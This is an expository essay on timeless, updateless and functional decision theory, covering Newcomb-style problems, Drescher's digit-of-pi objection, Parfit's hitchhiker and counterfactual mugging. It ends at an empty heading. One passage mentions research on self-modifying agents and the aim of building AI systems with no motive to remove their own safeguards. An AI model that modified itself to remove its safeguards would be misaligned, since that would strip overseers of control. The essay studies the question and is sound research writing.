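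Whether these problems are decision-determined depends on whether "depends" is read causally or logically. In the two-box problem, box B is full, and two people who take the same boxes receive the same money whatever theory they follow. On the causal reading, the payoff depends only on the act, so the problem is even action-determined. But if the timeless player's computation had output "both", the simulated agent would also have taken both boxes, and box B would be empty. The output "both" is therefore worth $1,000 to a timeless player and $1,001,000 to anyone else. On the logical reading, then, the payoff depends on something about the player besides its decision, and the problem is unfair. Yudkowsky needs the logical reading to exclude the problem, but that reading relies on the same dependence on L that causal theorists reject.

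Critics can build games like the ten-box one against other theories by simulating a follower of the theory they want to defeat. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this in a footnote about Fiona, their imaginary follower of functional decision theory. If someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does, Fiona always loses, while causal and evidential agents may win. They suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with a causal agent's result in the matching game, which punishes everyone who acts as a copy of the causal agent does. But they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, and no formal criterion of fairness.

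The two-box problem shows why this conversion is difficult. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, box B is empty, and no player can get more than $1,000, so the CDT player does no worse than anyone else. By contrast, in another game, Omega simulates each player and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player didn't take. This game treats everyone alike, and anyone can expect $50 by choosing at random, as long as the simulation doesn't make the same random choice.

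Whether TDT is reflectively consistent in the two-box problem depends on exactly what Omega simulates. A timeless player who becomes a CDT agent beforehand earns an extra $1,000 if the simulated agent has no chance to rewrite itself. If the simulated agent does have that chance, it also becomes a CDT agent and takes both boxes, leaving the player with only $1,000.

No theory can win every game, so one practical response is to ask which games agents are likely to meet. People and machines often try to predict what an agent will do, but they have less reason to simulate a follower of one particular theory and then offer the results to somebody else. This suggests that agents will meet games where TDT succeeds more often than games where it fails, but that is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the definition of a decision-determined problem.

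### From Gloria to a decision theory

Yudkowsky defines Gloria by the results of her choices and doesn't specify how she finds V(d), so she is not a decision theory. Finding V(d) requires working out what would follow from each decision, which observed averages don't always show. In Newcomb's Soda, chocolate eaters are richer on average, but not because they decided to eat chocolate. An evidential theorist who used the averages to find V(d) would have Gloria eat chocolate.

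TDT finds V(d) by drawing the graph, setting L to d and reading off the expected payoff. It matches Gloria if L has arrows to all the right predictions and copies, but people still have to place those arrows by judgment. There is also no wholly independent check on the results. Altair defines a correct result as one that maximises expected utility, but says that intuition partly determines what counts as doing so.

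The self-modification argument also doesn't single out TDT. A CDT agent that foresees Newcomb's problem wants to become an agent that takes only box B, and a fixed instruction to do so would work as well as a new theory. If the agent expects many problems that it can't list in advance, a general rule is more useful than a list of instructions, but any rule that reproduced Gloria's decisions would work as well as TDT.

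TDT can fail the same test. In Wei Dai's three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a timeless designer does better by submitting a CDT agent than by submitting a copy of itself. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai presented this as proof that TDT isn't reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant TDT for problems in which Omega's behaviour is a direct function of the agent's behaviour. In Dai's game, the other players respond to how the submitted agent's decision depends on theirs, so different algorithms face different payoff tables.

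Researchers continued to work on reflective consistency after TDT. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, with the aim of building AI systems that have no motive to remove their own safeguards. The decision theories for which it sketches results are versions of updateless decision theory.

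## Which other computations change with the agent's own

The graph of a decision problem is easy to draw when every relevant process runs the agent's own computation, L, as the two pumps and the exact copies do. Most predictors and opponents run a different computation. They may use a simpler approximation of the agent, or reason about its program without running it. TDT then needs a rule for which other computations' outputs change when the agent supposes a different output for L.

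### Dependence as inference

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that a choice determines every instantiation of the agent's computation and of other computations that depend on it. Gary Drescher asked him what "depend" meant and quoted the answer in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). A computation M depends on a computation L if supposing that L has a certain output lets us infer something new about M's output, "relative to our current state of non-omniscient logical knowledge". In the simplest case, each possible output of L implies an exact output of M. When it doesn't, Yudkowsky suggested using a probability distribution over M's outputs.

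The definition gives sensible answers in simple cases. For example, a third pump might have a controller that provably always does the opposite of the shared program. Assuming that L is "fast" then implies that the third pump runs slow, and assuming that L is "slow" implies that it runs fast, so its speed depends on L even though its program is different.

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky has a clear rule only for the strictest kind of dependence. If one mathematical claim is true exactly when another is, they have the same probability and can share a node. He doubts that Pearl's graphs, which represent chains of causes efficiently, suit anything looser, because a chain of proofs screens things off in a different pattern. Suppose A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, and each step can fail. Someone who knows that A happened can still learn about D by checking B or C. But if A *implies* B, B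 implies C and C implies D, then someone who knows A and has followed the proof is already certain of D, and checking B or C adds nothing.

Approximate predictions are harder still, because nobody has a theorem that bounds the error of short cuts for predicting people. By contrast, the Rabin–Miller test, a quick check for prime numbers, provably passes a composite number for at most a quarter of the possible test values, so ten independent rounds wrongly pass it less than once in a million times. Even without a theorem about people, Yudkowsky needs his arrow with a chance of error from Andy's computation to an approximate prediction, because two unconnected nodes would be independent, and an observer who saw Andy take one box could infer nothing about its contents. He offers this arrow only as an ad hoc, pragmatic solution, and would abandon it if it ever made someone treat a world as likely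 when they could work out that it isn't.

### A choice that seems to determine a digit of pi

Drescher objects that the definition counts too many computations as dependent on the agent's own. In his example, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent looking at a full large box to predict whether the agent would take only that box (P). The predictor also picks a huge number i at random and computes whether the ith digit of pi is zero (Z). The agent learns i but can't compute the digit, so it gives Z a probability of 10%. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if exactly one of P and Z is true.

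| Would the agent take one box on seeing the million? (P) | Is the digit zero? (Z) | Large box |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Full |
| Yes | Yes | Empty |
| No | No | Empty |
| No | Yes | Full |

Now suppose the agent looks and sees the million. It knows that the simulation is infallible, so P is true exactly when L is "one box". Since the box is full, the digit is nonzero if L is "one box" and zero if L is "both". Each output of L therefore implies an exact answer about the digit, which is the clearest kind of dependence in Yudkowsky's definition. An agent that cares enough about the digit being zero will take both boxes to make it zero. Drescher thinks this is plainly the wrong decision, because the agent has no choice about a digit of pi.

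Wei Dai supposed that a zero digit is worth a billion dollars to the agent in this case. Under Yudkowsky's definition, an agent that sees the million dollars assigns a value of $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,001,001,000 to two-boxing. Dai instead calculated how much each response to a full box is worth before the agent looks, with the chance of a zero digit fixed at 10%. He assumed that the agent takes both boxes if the large one is empty.

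| Response to a full box | If the digit is zero (10%) | If it is not (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Take both | $1,001,001,000 | $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

The billion adds $100 million to both rows, so it cancels out. One-boxing is better by $799,100 because it makes the large box full nine times out of ten. In Dai's method, the agent ignores what it has seen when working out what depends on its choice. This is the central idea of updateless decision theory, and it needs a separate defence.

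Some participants in the discussion saw nothing to fix. One said TDT should bite the bullet. If the agent longs to see a green light that flashes when the digit is zero, why take one box and guarantee that the light stays off? Drescher answered by imagining many players, each with a different digit. Per hundred players of each kind, the averages are:

| Players who respond to a full box by | Digit is zero | See a full box | See a full box and have a zero digit |
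|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Taking both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Two-boxers get no more zeros than one-boxers, and far fewer millions. But another participant pointed out that in the last column, every two-boxer who sees the million also has a zero digit, and suggested that an agent who takes both boxes is therefore choosing to be one of them. Drescher replied that this isn't so if the large box would probably have been empty had the agent been a two-boxer. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the digit stays fixed while the contents of the box vary, which the table of players can't establish.

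A timeless theorist has a better reason not to accept this result. An evidential agent avoids chewing gum because abstaining would be good news about a gene it can't affect. Yudkowsky rejected that reasoning, but the agent that takes both boxes because doing so would be good news about a digit reasons the same way. Under this definition, TDT makes the evidential agent's mistake when the fact the agent can't affect is mathematical.

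Another participant in the discussion thought the dispute was about the word "depends". On Yudkowsky's definition, they said, the acidity of water "depends on" the result of a litmus test because the result reveals it, which is harmless as long as nobody takes the word to mean more. Drescher pointed out that the word does mean more in the theory. When comparing options, the agent has to change the output of any computation that counts as dependent along with L, so an agent that treated litmus paper this way would try to make water less acidic by dyeing the paper blue.

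### Yudkowsky's two repairs

Yudkowsky agreed that Drescher had found an unfinished part of the theory, and he saw two ways to finish it. One was to draw a complete graph of mathematics showing which facts make others true. The other was to distinguish mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning from mathematical knowledge gained by observation. In Drescher's case, the agent knows that exactly one of P and Z is true only because it has looked in a box. The graph could represent the box's contents as a physical variable with arrows from both P and Z. Setting L would then change P and the contents, but not Z.

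A graph of mathematics would have to distinguish between implications that ordinary logic treats as equally valid. Mathematicians knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. In elementary logic, "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" is just as valid, but people don't treat the two implications alike. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people reason about what follows from a mathematical claim in some way that goes beyond logical implication, though he couldn't say how.

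Drescher doubted that this approach was coherent. A causal graph cannot contain loops, and he saw no reason why arrows that stand for logical implication would never form one. Other participants added that the graph would be infinite for most interesting theories, and that negating any true mathematical statement would imply every other statement. Drescher also asked why anyone who had such a graph would still need TDT, since they could check the graph directly to see whether the agent's one-boxing would lead to a full box, and choose accordingly. Dai said he had taken basically this approach in updateless decision theory.

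Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, but Drescher thought it was impossible to separate reasoning from looking. Suppose an agent gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover and reads that it is true. If this counts as looking, the agent can't use the result to work out what depends on its choice, and TDT will make even worse mistakes. If it counts as reasoning, the original problem comes back. The predictor could simulate the whole universe, prove that its laws and starting conditions lead to a million dollars in the box, and tell the agent, which would then have the same information as a theorem even with its eyes closed.

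In response, Yudkowsky proposed that L controls something only if the two are correlated for a reason that doesn't involve anyone having already computed L. Once a physical process has computed L, everything that follows from the result belongs in the physical part of the graph, where influence runs only along the arrows. This rule deals with the theorem about the universe, since the predictor's simulation must include the agent's decision. Without such a rule, he wrote, a decision would be correlated with the price of fish and the weather. Anyone can combine an agent's choice with an unrelated fact, as Drescher's predictor does, and show the agent the result.

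He tested the rule on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Omega truthfully tells the agent that the agent and Agent X make the same decision. If Omega found this out by running both and comparing the results, Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and cooperating wouldn't change what is written on it. But if the agent can see from the two programs that they must give the same output, without yet knowing which output, it should treat Agent X's move as depending on its own.

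One participant disagreed, arguing that Omega's announcement leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes, so the agent should cooperate whatever the reason for the match. Another answered that you couldn't choose the nth digit of pi even if Omega said your choice would match it. The second participant has the better argument when the agent knows that Agent X is a piece of paper. If the agent doesn't know what Agent X is, Agent X might be a copy of the agent, and the announcement makes that more likely. The agent then has to weigh the chance that Agent X is a copy against the chance that it is a piece of paper, as it did with opponents who might be different.

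A simpler version of the repair bans inferring one mathematical fact from another through a physical observation. This works for the digit of pi but fails in another game from the same discussion. The agent chooses a box numbered 0, 1 or 2. A computation the agent can't carry out has produced a hidden number H, also 0, 1 or 2, and a perfect predictor has forecast the agent's choice as P. If the agent chooses box c, it wins 10 to the power ((H + c) mod 3) dollars, which is $1, $10 or $100, where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. A screen shows F = (H − P) mod 3.

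Suppose the screen shows 0, so H = P. Since the prediction is perfect, H also equals the agent's choice:

| Choice | Hidden number | (H + c) mod 3 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $100 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | $10 |

The agent should choose 1, because choosing (F + 1) mod 3 always wins $100. For every value of the hidden number H, some screen display is consistent with this strategy. An agent that may not combine the display with its own choice to learn about H has no reason to prefer any box, and wins $37 on average. Yudkowsky's original definition picks the right box here, although it gets the pi game wrong. The agent doesn't control H in either game, but in this one it needs the information it can get by combining its choice with the display. A good repair has to let the agent use that information without treating H as something it can change.

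By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky had sketched a model with two layers. The upper layer would represent uncertainty about mathematics as a network in which inferences run in both directions, and the lower layer would represent uncertainty about physical facts as an ordinary causal graph. To evaluate an option, the agent would change L in the upper layer, draw the logical conclusions there, and then work out their effects in the lower layer. Anything the agent had learned by observing the effects of its own decision would stay in the lower layer. Yudkowsky conceded that he only hoped this last rule was a special case of something more elegant.

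### When the agent learns more mathematics

Because Yudkowsky defines dependence relative to what the agent knows, the agent may have to redraw its graph when it learns new mathematical facts. Suppose a different company wrote the second pump's program in another language, and nobody has compared it with the first. The graph needs two nodes, perhaps with an uncertain arrow between them. If an engineer then proves that the programs always give the same output, the agent merges the two nodes. If the engineer finds that the second program always outputs "slow", whatever the gauge reads, the agent removes the arrow. The first program should then run its own pump fast, even though the pumps haven't changed, because one fast pump and one slow one drain 4 units an hour.

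Evidence can also refute an ordinary causal graph, as it would if equally wet sidewalks were more slippery in winter. A modeller who is unsure about an arrow can include that uncertainty as a gating variable. But in the pump example, this variable would represent whether the two programs agree given a high reading, which depends partly on the value of L. Suppose both programs actually output "slow", and the agent considers outputting "fast". If it holds the agreement fixed, both pumps run fast and drain nothing, whereas they drain 4 units if it holds the other program's output fixed. The gating variable doesn't settle which to hold fixed, and the same question arose with the digit of pi.

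Drescher found a version of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which redrawing the graph costs the agent nearly a million dollars. Box B is opaque again, and the predictor doesn't run the agent's program. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent can simulate the predictor in full, and does so to learn the prediction. It then learns nothing new about the prediction by supposing a different value for L, so by Yudkowsky's definition the prediction no longer depends on L, and the agent takes both boxes. But the predictor understands that such an agent will simulate it and take both, so it has left box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation would have kept the arrow from L to the prediction, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

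*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes this as a type of problem where more computing power appears to hurt the agent, and credits the researcher Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model of it. The agent could protect itself by not running the simulation. But Yudkowsky had criticised CDT because a causal agent would pay to stay ignorant of whether the Predictor had already moved, and a timeless agent that avoids calculating the prediction is in much the same position.

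One could instead say that the prediction still depends on L after the agent has learned the prediction. That seems right, since the predictor based it on what kind of agent this is. However, the graph includes the logical node because it explains a correlation between things that an observer doesn't know. If the prediction still depends on L once the agent knows the prediction, that dependence must rest on something other than the agent's ignorance.

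### From graphs to programs and proofs

Dai avoided the graph by writing the whole decision problem as a computer program. For the pi problem, his program calls the agent's code, S, once in the predictor's simulation and once when the agent chooses. The agent looks for the S that gives the highest expected payout.

Drescher objected that writing S twice, as Dai's program does, can assume the answer. In an alternative program, the predictor could call S1, a separate piece of code identical to S. Both programs give the same payout for whatever S actually outputs. But they differ on what the payout would be if S had a different output, because the prediction would change in Dai's version and stay the same in the other. Writing S twice therefore already assumes that the prediction depends on the choice, and a two-boxer would write S1 instead. Another participant thought this only showed that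 the problem was underspecified. Drescher replied that the physical facts were fully specified, and that the theory had to determine what would follow from each option.

Dai answered that S is a fixed piece of code, not a variable. The kind of agent he had in mind would consider every possible world program and find those that call S with its own memories and observations. This helps the agent find out which world it is in. But it still has to evaluate outputs that its fixed code will not produce, and Drescher's two programs give different results for those outputs.

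Soares and Fallenstein faced the same difficulty four years later, when they tried to state updateless decision theory precisely. A graph-based version would need some way to recognise the agent's algorithm inside other programs, even if it were written in an unfamiliar language or deliberately disguised. A search for exact copies would still miss an opponent they imagine, which does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the right graph, the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness each have an arrow to the opponent's act. Other programs may correlate with the agent without referring to it, for instance because they use a rough model of how it behaves.

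They then made Drescher's point about the graph of mathematics in another form. The environment is itself an algorithm that computes how well the agent does. Anyone who could work out how a supposition about the agent affects every other algorithm could apply this directly to the environment and would have no need for a graph. This led to a definition based on proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Write A for the agent's program and E for the environment:

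1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the agent's options in order.
3. For each option, check whether arithmetic proves "if A outputs this option, then E produces this outcome".
4. Choose the first option for which there is such a proof. If no option has one for this outcome, move on to the next outcome.

Their example is a blackmailer who has read the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and does so only when confident that the agent will pay. The agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The agent first searches for a proof that one of its actions leads to 0. If A pays when blackmailed, the blackmailer releases the virus, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0.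 If A refuses, the blackmailer foresees this and never releases the virus, so there is a proof that refusing leads to 0, and the agent refuses. The agent doesn't need to be told where the blackmailer's model of it is, because any proof about E has to take that model into account.

This is the most exact account so far of what depends on L. It is only a definition, since no computer can check in general whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept that, but object that the method needs a proof of a definite outcome, which rules out environments that involve chance. They add that proofs may also be missing when other agents are searching for proofs about this one.

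A more basic fault comes from treating "if" as logical implication. Suppose A is a trivial program that always outputs "Low", and the options High, Medium and Low would lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that A does not output "Medium". Because a false statement implies anything, one can also prove that if A outputs "Medium", the outcome is worth 3. The search may then rank Medium as A's best option. This is the same as Goodman's problem of the unheated butter, except that all the facts here are mathematical.

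An agent that runs this search on itself avoids the problem. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the agent won't choose Medium. It would also prove that Medium leads to the best outcome, so the search would select Medium, and arithmetic would have proved something false. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof can mislead the agent. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. It holds only because the agent can't rule out any of its options before it chooses. Yudkowsky excused the timeless agent for imagining impossible worlds on similar grounds. The result doesn't explain what would have happened if a program with a known output had done something else, which is the kind of question "agent simulates predictor" raises about the agent itself.

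Good predictors can also do badly. In a game by Slepnev, a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows only that the other player is an excellent predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply to 9, so the weaker predictor does better, as with the two drivers in Chicken.

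To handle chance, an agent could replace the search for proofs with probabilities and calculate the average value of the outcome given that A outputs each option. This fails if A certainly won't choose some option, because that option has probability zero and conditioning on it is undefined. Giving the option a tiny probability makes conditioning possible, but the result can still mislead the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a bad option and will take the good one only if cosmic rays damage its hardware. Conditioning on the good option then implies that the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. That expense counts against the good option, even though it results from the damage that caused the choice and not from the option itself. TDT avoids this by cutting the arrows into L, but a probability distribution over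 statements of arithmetic has no arrows to cut.

They conclude that a satisfactory theory would have to specify which laws of logic would fail if a program output something it doesn't actually output, and how this would affect everything else. They aren't sure that the question has an answer.

### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues returned to graphs in 2023 with a way of representing the dispute that doesn't require a theory of impossible mathematics. In a *mechanised* causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Leaving out the mechanism for the payoff, their graph of Newcomb's problem has these arrows:

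decision rule → decision
decision rule → predictor's method → prediction
decision → payoff ← prediction

The three theories treat this one graph differently. Writing U for the payoff:

EDT: E[U | decision = d, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(decision = d), observations]

Functional decision theory: E[U | do(rule = r)]

E stands for expected value. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent reasons backwards from the decision to the rule and forwards to the prediction. It values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Functional decision theory, TDT's successor, sets the rule and gets the same figures. A causal agent cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision and takes both boxes. The last formula also leaves out the agent's observations, which distinguishes functional decision theory from TDT.

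MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. They point out that a causal model has to specify how someone would intervene on each variable. Both twins have the same source code, which a computer compiles into a decision rule for each. If an intervention changes the compiled rule in one machine, the other twin's rule stays the same, and the correlation between them comes from a common cause. If it changes how that source code compiles everywhere, both rules change, and the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to its twin's. They call this second model logical-causal. CDT defects in the first graph, functional decision theory cooperates in the second, and EDT cooperates in both.

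Asking how someone would intervene also gives a good answer about the digit of pi. If the agent's source code compiled differently everywhere, the predictor's simulation would change but the digit would not, whatever the agent could infer about it from a full box. The same test keeps the arrow from the agent's computation to the predictor's in "agent simulates predictor", as long as the predictor's reasoning responds to the agent's code, because the test doesn't depend on what the agent knows about the prediction.

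But the test fails in the case that seemed to need a logical node most. Suppose two programmers who have never met write decision programs in different languages, like the Mayan and Chinese engineers with their multipliers, and someone proves that the programs always agree. Changing how one program compiles would not affect the other, so an agent relying on this test would defect against its counterpart even though it could be certain that their moves will match. Yudkowsky's definition gives the answer a timeless theorist wants here, but it also makes digits of pi depend on choices. To get both cases right, a theory has to explain why a proof that two programs agree supports an arrow between them while a full box in Drescher's game does not. Yudkowsky's rule about who has already computed L comes closest, but it has no precise statement.

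With better probabilities for mathematical claims, such as those Levine hopes to get from logical induction, an agent could estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate. It would still need to know whether that estimate should change when it supposes a different output for itself. In both the mechanised graphs and Yudkowsky's, the person who draws the arrows decides this.

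## Observations, whole policies, and the replacement of timeless decision theory

An agent with a correct causal graph still needs a rule for using its observations. The pump program read its gauge, raised its estimate of the chance of rain to 69% and then compared its options. That was safe because neither the rain nor the gauge reading depended on the program's output. Other agents observe things that do depend on their output, because somebody predicted the output and acted on the prediction.

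### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift to the city, on condition that it withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. The problem is whether it should pay once it reaches the city.

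A causal agent refuses to pay because it is already safe and gains nothing by paying. An evidential agent also refuses, although it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It already knows that it is in the city, so paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

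Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves, and his *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains the solution. A timeless agent conditions on its starting state, and it also recomputes what any already known consequence of its output would have been if the output had been different. In the city, it reasons that the driver would have left it in the desert if it had decided not to pay, so it pays. It would do so even without having made a binding promise, and even if the driver had made her forecast without telling it.

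The recomputation makes all the difference:

| | Rescue held fixed | Rescue recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$990,000 |

In the right-hand column, an agent that would pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying. An agent that would refuse has a 99% chance of dying.

Yudkowsky's two instructions conflict in this case. The rescue is a consequence of L, but the agent's memory of the rescue is part of its starting state, s. If the agent reads p(o | do(L = a), s) as an ordinary conditional probability, it keeps s fixed for both options and gets the left-hand column. To get the right-hand column, it has to let part of s vary with L.

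Pearl's method for counterfactuals offers a way to do this. One uses the evidence to revise the background terms, sets the variable, and recomputes everything downstream, including things one has observed. With a perfect driver, a timeless agent using this method pays. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, its answer depends on how likely it thought it was to pay. An agent that expected to pay takes the rescue as a sign that the driver read it correctly, so it supposes that refusing would have left it in the desert. An agent that was sure it would refuse takes the rescue as a sign that the driver made a mistake. If the same mistake would have made her misread a payer, this agent concludes that paying would have left it in the desert, so it refuses. The theory therefore endorses refusal for agents whose earlier probability of paying was below about 1%, though few agents would be that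 sure of refusing.

### Newcomb's problem with both boxes visible

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, which doesn't involve the digit of pi, raises the same question. Both boxes are transparent. The Predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full.

With the contents held fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend taking both. If the agent recomputes the contents, it has to allow for cases in which it would have seen an empty box, where a different computation determines what it does. Let q be the probability that it takes both boxes on seeing box B empty. With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time:

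value of one-boxing on seeing a full box = $990,000 + $10q

value of two-boxing on seeing a full box = $10,010 + $990q

If q is 1, as it should be, the values are $990,010 and $11,000.

Accounts of TDT differ on which calculation it uses. Yudkowsky's instruction to recompute known consequences favours one-boxing. But in the 2010 discussion of the digit of pi, the calculation for a timeless agent that had seen the million kept the box full under both options and let the digit vary. If the problem involved no digit, an agent that calculated this way would take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues' formula for functional decision theory leaves out the agent's observations, and if TDT differs by keeping them, it also takes both boxes. Yudkowsky's posts are better evidence of what he intended, since he explicitly claims that TDT pays the driver. But his 2010 paper lacks the formal algorithm that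 could have shown which calculation TDT uses.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the visible-box problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. In both, a predictor provides something worth $1,000,000 only if it expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told. Dying in the desert is vivid, and refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life.

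They also argue that CDT and EDT agents would commit to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face the problem, and that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold so that it couldn't see box B. A causal theorist can reply, as in the ordinary version, that it can be worth committing to an act that isn't rational on its own. The blindfold is more awkward for an evidential theorist, because EDT recommends one-boxing to a player who can't see the money and two-boxing to one who can.

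### Counterfactual mugging

Recomputing known consequences doesn't help when the agent has observed something that its output could not have affected. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging is the standard example. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

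| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, an agent would want to be one that pays. Once it has updated on tails, it no longer counts the $10,000 and refuses to pay. A TDT agent also refuses. Its causal graph has an arrow from L to Omega's prediction but not to the coin, so the coin stays at tails whatever value the agent gives L. The hitchhiker problem is different because the agent's rescue depends on L, so the agent can recompute it.

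Yudkowsky conceded the point in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He wrote that an agent that calculates its answer after seeing the coin doesn't get the reflectively consistent one, that he didn't know how to handle this, and that the problem fell outside the class TDT was meant for. This limits the theory's claim to reflective consistency, because a timeless agent that expected such a game would rewrite itself beforehand so that it would pay, just as a causal agent would rewrite itself before Newcomb's problem.

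### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009 because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In UDT, an agent with code S receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must choose an output Y. The agent treats the universe as a program that may call S at various points. Since it doesn't know which program the universe is, it considers many and gives each a weight.

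For each possible Y, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates how all these programs would run if S returned Y on input X. The agent then outputs the Y with the highest expected utility:

UDT: U(Y) = Σ p_Y(h) · u(h)

Here h is a list with one history for each program, and p_Y(h) is the probability the module assigns to that list, supposing that S returns Y. The agent learns from the input which calls to S it is choosing for, but the input never changes the weights of the programs.

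Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program of this kind. The agent starts with $100. If Omega asks for money, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S pays. If the coin lands the other way, the program calls a function that predicts whether S would pay if asked, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is yes. S's output on the same input affects both branches, and each branch keeps a weight of one half, so paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and refusing leaves it with $100. Paying is better even if the prediction is imperfect, as long as it makes a favourable prediction more likely by over one percentage point.

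An agent that never updates can still learn from experience, as Dai shows with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and a logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities. It should give the ordinary Bayesian answers, which are a probability of 1/2 that the first ball is red and, if it is, 4/9 that the second is too. When the agent chooses its output for the input "the first ball was red", the orders that begin with white contribute the same amount to every option, because the program never calls S with that input in those orders. They cancel out, and the agent behaves as if it had ruled them out. In the mugging, the heads branch doesn't cancel out, because Omega's prediction there depends on what the agent does after tails.

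### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's first algorithm chooses an output for one input at a time. In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he described a version that evaluates a whole strategy, which assigns an output to every input. In February 2010 he made this the official rule, to fix what he called a bug in the original.

The two pumps show why the change matters. Suppose their controllers now have the labels 1 and 2, and the shared program can read its own label. The program run on label 1 and the program run on label 2 are different computations, since their inputs differ. If the program chooses for label 1 alone, it has the same trouble as a causal agent, because its best output depends on an uncertain q, the probability that it outputs "fast" on label 2. Choosing a policy removes this uncertainty:

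| Output on label 1 | Output on label 2 | Units drained |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 0 |
| Slow | Slow | 2 |
| Fast | Slow | 4 |
| Slow | Fast | 4 |

The program needs only a fixed way of breaking ties, such as taking the first of the best policies in a list. Both controllers then follow the same policy but do different things.

Dai called his version "evidential" and Yudkowsky's "causal". To evaluate a strategy T, Dai's agent temporarily adds the axiom that S is equivalent to T, recalculates all its probabilities, and computes the expected utility, without cutting any arrows. Dai asked what advantage the causal approach had. One answer was that a graph can show that an act and an outcome are correlated even though the act doesn't influence the outcome. Another participant suspected that the difference might disappear once the agent stopped updating.

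That suspicion is plausible for agents that know their own code, since they learn nothing new about their genes from their choices. For an agent that doesn't know which program it is, like Louie with his two possible computations, the axiom could still be evidence about the gene.

In the comments on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Dai and Yudkowsky also discussed whether UDT needs causal graphs. Dai thought the agent could substitute "return A6" for S in the world program and see what happened. Yudkowsky replied that this would work if the agent could run all of reality outside itself as a program. But in our universe, the transistors in an agent's computer exert a gravitational pull on everything else, so the agent can't simulate the rest exactly before it has finished computing itself. It has to use an approximate model, and then it needs rules about which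 conclusions to draw. For example, someone who learns that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy should conclude that somebody else did, but someone who asks what would have happened had Oswald not fired may conclude that nobody would have shot Kennedy. Yudkowsky thought Dai was relying on a mathematical intuition module to draw the right conclusions without explaining how, and he wanted to replace part of it with a causal graph.

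### The replies and the case against

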